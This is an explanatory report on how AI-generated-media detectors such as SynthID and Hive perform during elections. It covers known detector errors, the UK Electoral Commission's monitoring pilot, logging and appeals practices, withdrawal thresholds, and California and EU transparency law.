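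On 7 January 2025, after the election, TrueMedia announced that it would end access after 13 January and then close all accounts and data, which gave users six days to download their records. Closing the service was better than leaving an unmaintained detector online. But a photographer whose picture the tool had wrongly flagged in October could no longer use it to check the picture again, while screenshots of the verdict could still circulate. Anyone who opens a detector for an election should plan to answer questions about its verdicts for months after the vote.

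Open tools also help people who want to discredit real evidence. Chomnalez and Marchl report that after Hive wrongly flagged the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu, anti-Israel and pro-Iran users posted the clip beside Hive's result and claimed this proved he had been killed. Other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic.

Someone who wants a genuine recording flagged as fake can try several detectors in the hope that one flags it. If five free detectors each flag 8% of genuine items and their errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one flags the recording. Cutting every detector's false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce that chance to about 5%, but the person could still crop the file, save it again and rerun the detectors.

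### Journalists and election staff only

According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), Google limited its SynthID Detector to media professionals and researchers until October 2026. The best argument for limiting access is that professionals check a flag against other evidence. A newsroom that traces all 142 of the example detector's flags before publishing loses some staff time, while members of the public might post many of the 72 false ones the same evening. Limited access also makes it harder for a forger to submit a fake repeatedly until it passes.

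The drawback is that somebody has to decide who counts as a journalist. Large news organisations will qualify easily, but a freelance reporter, a village newsletter or an exile website may not, so limits on access would probably widen the detection equity gap. Even professionals had to join a waiting list for Google's portal, according to Schenk's article *Warning* on the fact-checking site Lead Stories.

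Meanwhile, Google told everyone else on its web page to ask Gemini, its chatbot. The public could still get SynthID checks despite the restriction, but through a chatbot instead of directly from the detector. Two of the faults that outsiders found in 2026 appeared in the chatbot version.

Snopes used SynthID to expose a fake hospital picture of Senator McConnell. This is the tool's best-known success, but it is weak evidence for opening a detector to everyone, because Snopes is a professional fact-checker and a limited release could have included it.

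### One institution that checks and alerts

The UK's Electoral Commission is building a system that searches social media itself instead of waiting for people to upload items. Ball reports that its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, described the plan in October 2026. An AI system would analyse posts as they appear and flag some to staff, who would review them and alert the candidate or party concerned. The commission wants to do this within three hours of the first post. It would not wait to find the culprit, because that takes weeks or months, if it is possible at all.

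In a pilot during the May 2026 local elections, the system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these, about 7%, "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. Some of the other 137 may have been fakes too trivial to pursue rather than false alarms. If the system had alerted candidates directly, they would have received about 14 other alerts for every one that staff thought serious.

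The system flagged about 1 post in 20,000, while the example detector would have flagged about 240,000 of the three million. Such a strict filter probably misses some fakes, and Rangarajan gave no figure for misses. Checking a small sample of unflagged posts would not reveal much, because even if staff examined 300 at random and found no fakes, up to 1% of the posts, or 30,000, could still be fake. The commission would learn more by testing the system on fakes made for the purpose and counting how many it flags.

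Outsiders cannot run the commission's tool, so they cannot keep testing a genuine recording until the tool wrongly flags it. However, an official false alarm would do more damage than a stranger's screenshot of one, because a candidate could quote it. The commission reduces this risk by not judging candidates' rival claims and focusing on posts that could undermine the running of the election. It can settle those with certainty because it knows whether a poll is going ahead.

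A fake can stay online after it is detected. Ireland's commission said it found the Connolly video within minutes, yet the video stayed up for almost 12 hours. The UK system will therefore help most if the candidate can respond publicly at once. A system that alerts only candidates does not help a voter check a doubtful clip unless the UK commission also publishes its findings. Rangarajan doubts that the UK commission is the right place for major social media monitoring and thinks others could do it better. The commission already faces 30,000 to 40,000 cyberattacks a month.

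Who should have access depends on the type of detector. A watermark reader suits public release because a genuine photograph should carry no watermark. A classifier that flags 8% of real items is safer with people who will investigate each flagged item, and their institution can then publish the evidence they find instead of the classifier's score. A developer that releases a classifier to the public anyway can at least limit repeated uploads of nearly identical files.

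### How outsiders found the errors in Google's tools

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of an activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes how its reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and the earlier photograph to Gemini and asked for a SynthID check. Gemini's output indicated that all or part of the first two were likely generated or modified with Google AI and that the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this output.

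Google then said it could not reproduce the result. When the reporters tried again, Gemini did not mention SynthID, called the White House picture an authentic photograph and described the weeping woman as stoic. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini said a SynthID analysis showed that Google AI had not made the picture.

The second answer was certainly wrong, since the White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored. The first and third contradict each other, and The Intercept could not determine whether the detector had first reported a mark that was not there or had later missed a real one. Its reporters had not saved the wording of their first question, but they gave Google the files and asked it to check its logs. After several exchanges, a Google spokesperson told them, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

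In July, Schenk found a pattern in another fault. He had Gemini make an image of a confused robot and animate it, then took a photograph and a short video of a confused human. In each of four new chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its real or AI-made counterpart and asked again. Gemini repeated its first answer every time, so it wrongly flagged two real files and missed two AI-made ones, although the screen showed each time that it was contacting a verification tool. Several colleagues reproduced the fault with other files.

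Schenk reported the fault through Gemini's feedback button and looked for a personal contact at Google. On 16 July a company representative wrote to Lead Stories that a fix had reached users worldwide, and Lead Stories' own tests appeared to confirm it. The July fault does not easily explain the January answers, because in the first of them Gemini gave different results for different files in the same chat.

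A benchmark that submitted each file in a new chat would not have found the July fault. The watermark reader may have worked correctly throughout, but a user who checked one AI image and then ten real photographs in the same chat would have received ten false alarms. Developers therefore need to test the whole product as people use it, as well as the detector inside it.

Google opened the separate SynthID Detector site to everyone on 7 October. That day, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) described a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Google's tools had generated the whole picture, but Gemini classified it as a real photograph of the two men with the mascot added.

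Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the SynthID Detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that no AI was used, because a staff member may have touched up a picture in an app without knowing that it used AI. As Constantin notes, the detector's result doesn't distinguish a file made by AI from one only edited with it. A politician could therefore be accused of forgery when someone had only brightened the sky in a photo.

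### Records and repeat tests

A record of a detector's answers does not reveal which ones were wrong, but it can help investigators once somebody complains. For each check, a developer should log:

- the version of the model and its threshold
- whether the file came through a website, an app or a chatbot
- the score and the exact words that the user saw
- a fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents

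The result page should give the user a reference number for the log entry. If Gemini's first answer in January had carried one, Google could have looked up the entry instead of asking for the prompt. The log does not need to include the picture, because the fingerprint is enough to show that a particular file received a particular result. Even a small change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so anyone who wants to contest a result should keep the exact file.

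The developer should also submit control items, files whose origin it knows, through the public page every day. It should vary their order, sometimes submitting several in one session and sometimes submitting the same item twice. A real photograph submitted straight after an AI image would have exposed the July fault. Some control items should be cropped, since Reuters found in July that Meta's checker missed cropped fakes from Meta's own image models, according to Constantin.

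Each month, and before each new version goes live, the developer should run two larger tests. One uses the same items every time, so a change in the results must come from the software. The other uses fakes from the newest generators and real photographs taken since the previous test, to check whether the published error rates still hold.

### Falling detection and changing base rates in the logs

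The share of uploads that the detector flags is the easiest figure to read from a log, but it can mislead. It depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, and different changes in these can produce the same share. The table shows the example detector's results per 1,000 uploads, starting from a base rate of 10% fakes.

| What changes | Items flagged | Fakes missed | Flags that are right |
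|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 142 | 30 | 49% |
| Detection rate falls from 70% to 40% | 112 | 60 | 36% |
| Share of fakes falls from 10% to 5% | 111 | 15 | 32% |
| Share of fakes rises from 10% to 20% | 204 | 60 | 69% |
| False-alarm rate rises from 8% to 15% | 205 | 30 | 34% |
| Share of fakes rises to 20% and detection rate falls to 39% | 142 | 122 | 55% |

If the number of flags falls from 142 to about 112, the detector may have become much worse or fakes may have become rarer. If it rises to about 205, there may be more fakes or more false alarms. In the last row the number of flags is still 142, although the detector misses four times as many fakes as before. This is plausible during a campaign, when forgers are busier and may have a new generator.

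Control items help distinguish these explanations because the developer knows how many of them are fake. If the detector still catches 70% of the control fakes while its flags on uploads fall, fakes have probably become rarer. This works only if the control set includes fakes made with the generators that forgers are using. Tracing a random sample of uploads can confirm the change in the base rate.

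Uploads whose origin is marked can also serve as controls. A developer that runs a classifier alongside a watermark reader can count how many watermarked uploads the classifier flags. If it flags 280 of 400 one month and 160 of 400 the next, it has become worse at detecting watermarked fakes, even if the base rate has changed. Uploads with a valid camera signature can be used to check for false alarms in the same way. Neither group is typical of all uploads, since forgers can avoid tools that add watermarks and few photographs carry signatures.

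The scores also help show what has changed. When fakes become more common but look the same as before, the group of high scores grows and keeps its shape, whereas a new generator that gets past the detector adds scores in the middle or at the low end. The developer should count distinct files as well as submissions, so that one viral picture does not change every figure in the log. Separate logs for languages, file types and phone models can reveal a fault that affects only one group.

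### Published errors and appeals

People who relied on a wrong result need to know about the mistake, so the developer should publish a list of known errors. Each entry should give the dates and versions affected, the cause if known, and the fix. For a fault like the one in July, the entry should tell anyone who checked several files in one chat to check them again.

People should be able to appeal to a human reviewer when the detector wrongly flags their picture or recording. The reviewer can ask for the original file, photographs taken around the same time with the same camera, or the name of a witness, and should keep these private. While the appeal is open, the result page should say that the result is under review.

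Each result should also have its own web address, so that if the reviewer overturns a flag, everyone who follows the link will see the correction. A screenshot won't update, but a journalist could use its reference number to look up the current result.

Appeals come from people harmed by false alarms, so they don't reveal misses, since a forger whose fake has passed has no reason to complain. To find misses, the developer can run every fake that fact-checkers expose through the version of the detector that was in use when the fake appeared.

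### When to withdraw a result

Before release, a developer should decide how many errors will lead it to withdraw the tool, because it may be tempted to keep a popular tool running once errors appear. Suppose the result page lists a false-alarm rate of 8%, meaning that the detector wrongly flags 8 of every 100 real pictures, and the developer tests it each month on 1,000 new real photographs. The developer could withdraw the tool if it flags 100 or more of them. If the false-alarm rate is still 8%, this will happen by chance in a little over 1 test in 100. If the rate has risen to 12%, it will happen in about 98% of tests. A threshold of 85 would be too low, since a tool with an unchanged 8% rate would reach it in about 3 tests in 10.

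The detection rate needs its own trigger, such as fewer than 120 catches among 200 fakes from the newest generators. A detector that still catches 70% of such fakes on average would almost never catch so few by chance.

The developer can sometimes withdraw only part of the tool. If the detection rate falls to 30% and the false-alarm rate stays at 8%, a flag is still 3.75 times as likely for a fake as for a real item. But a "nothing found" result becomes nearly worthless, because 70% of fakes and 92% of real items receive it. The developer could stop showing that result and continue to show flags. A fault like the one in July, where the answer depended on which file came first, justifies closing the affected route without waiting for a monthly test.

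### A rule for the last days of a campaign

Before the campaign begins, the developer should publish its rule for the last days, since any change during the final week could look like help for one side. The rule should take effect when voting opens, or a week before polling day if that is earlier. UK parliamentary elections can be called at short notice, so the developer always needs to have the rule ready.

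During this period, the developer should not install a new model or move the threshold. It may withdraw results, and it may repair a fault if the repaired tool passes the control tests. Reviewers should answer appeals about recordings of candidates within hours, and the Electoral Commission's three-hour target is a reasonable standard. If an item is about when, where or whether to vote, the page should send the user to the election office before it shows any verdict.

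It is harder to decide whether the tool should assess recordings of candidates at all in the last 48 hours before a vote. One reason to stop is that nobody may be able to correct either kind of error in time. But the fake Slovak recording appeared two days before the vote, and stopping then would leave people without the tool when they have the least other evidence. They would probably turn to another detector.

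A developer with reviewers could withhold automatic verdicts on these recordings until a person has checked them. It should show the same "under review" message for every such recording, because a message shown only after a high score would reveal that the detector had flagged the recording. A developer without reviewers should remove the headline and the score and show only the tool's error counts, with advice on finding the original source.

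### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act both require companies that make generative AI to help people recognise its output. Neither sets a maximum error rate for the tools that do this.

Lawmakers moved the start date of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The original version covered only providers whose generative AI had more than one million monthly users or visitors. They had to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system had made or altered an image, video or recording. TechInformed gives the penalty under that version as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately.

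SB 1000 changed these duties on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the act now covers providers of any size whose generative systems are publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions. It renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate for a tool that reads a provider's own marks. The tool must still be free, so a provider can no longer reserve it for journalists, but the provider may reasonably limit access to prevent malicious use. Providers may not ask users for more personal information than compliance strictly requires.

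SB 1000 also directs providers to ignore minor modifications when they assess whether AI altered a file. A California Assembly committee analysis lists these as changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, resizing, cropping, format conversion and noise removal. This should keep some pictures that an AI tool has only tidied from being flagged as altered, but the list does not include blurring a background.

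The California act requires providers to collect users' feedback on how well the tool works and to use that feedback to improve it. This is the closest the act comes to a duty to monitor errors. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no duty to publish errors or hear appeals.

In the EU, Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect, and Article 50(4) requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply. It calls for marking and detection that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible, but does not quantify any of these terms. The Commission will review the code at least every two years.

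Companies that sign the code must provide detection tools, usually for free, and present the results clearly. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, adds that smaller providers may charge a fee if the tool is expensive to run. The marks on AI content must survive ordinary processing such as screenshots. The code makes forensic detection optional because the methods are not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Forensic detection looks for AI content that has lost its marks, which public classifiers also try to do.

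| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California's original duties; the EU's Article 50 duties for new systems |
| 30 September 2026 | California's SB 1000 |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU's marking duty for systems already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California's duties for large online platforms and sites that host generative AI |
| 1 January 2028 | California's duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

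These duties apply to companies that make or use generative AI, or that host or record media. Neither law requires a company that only runs a classifier to offer it free, test it, or withdraw it when it fails. In the United States, such a company still needs evidence for any accuracy it advertises, because the FTC's ban on deceptive claims applies to all detectors.
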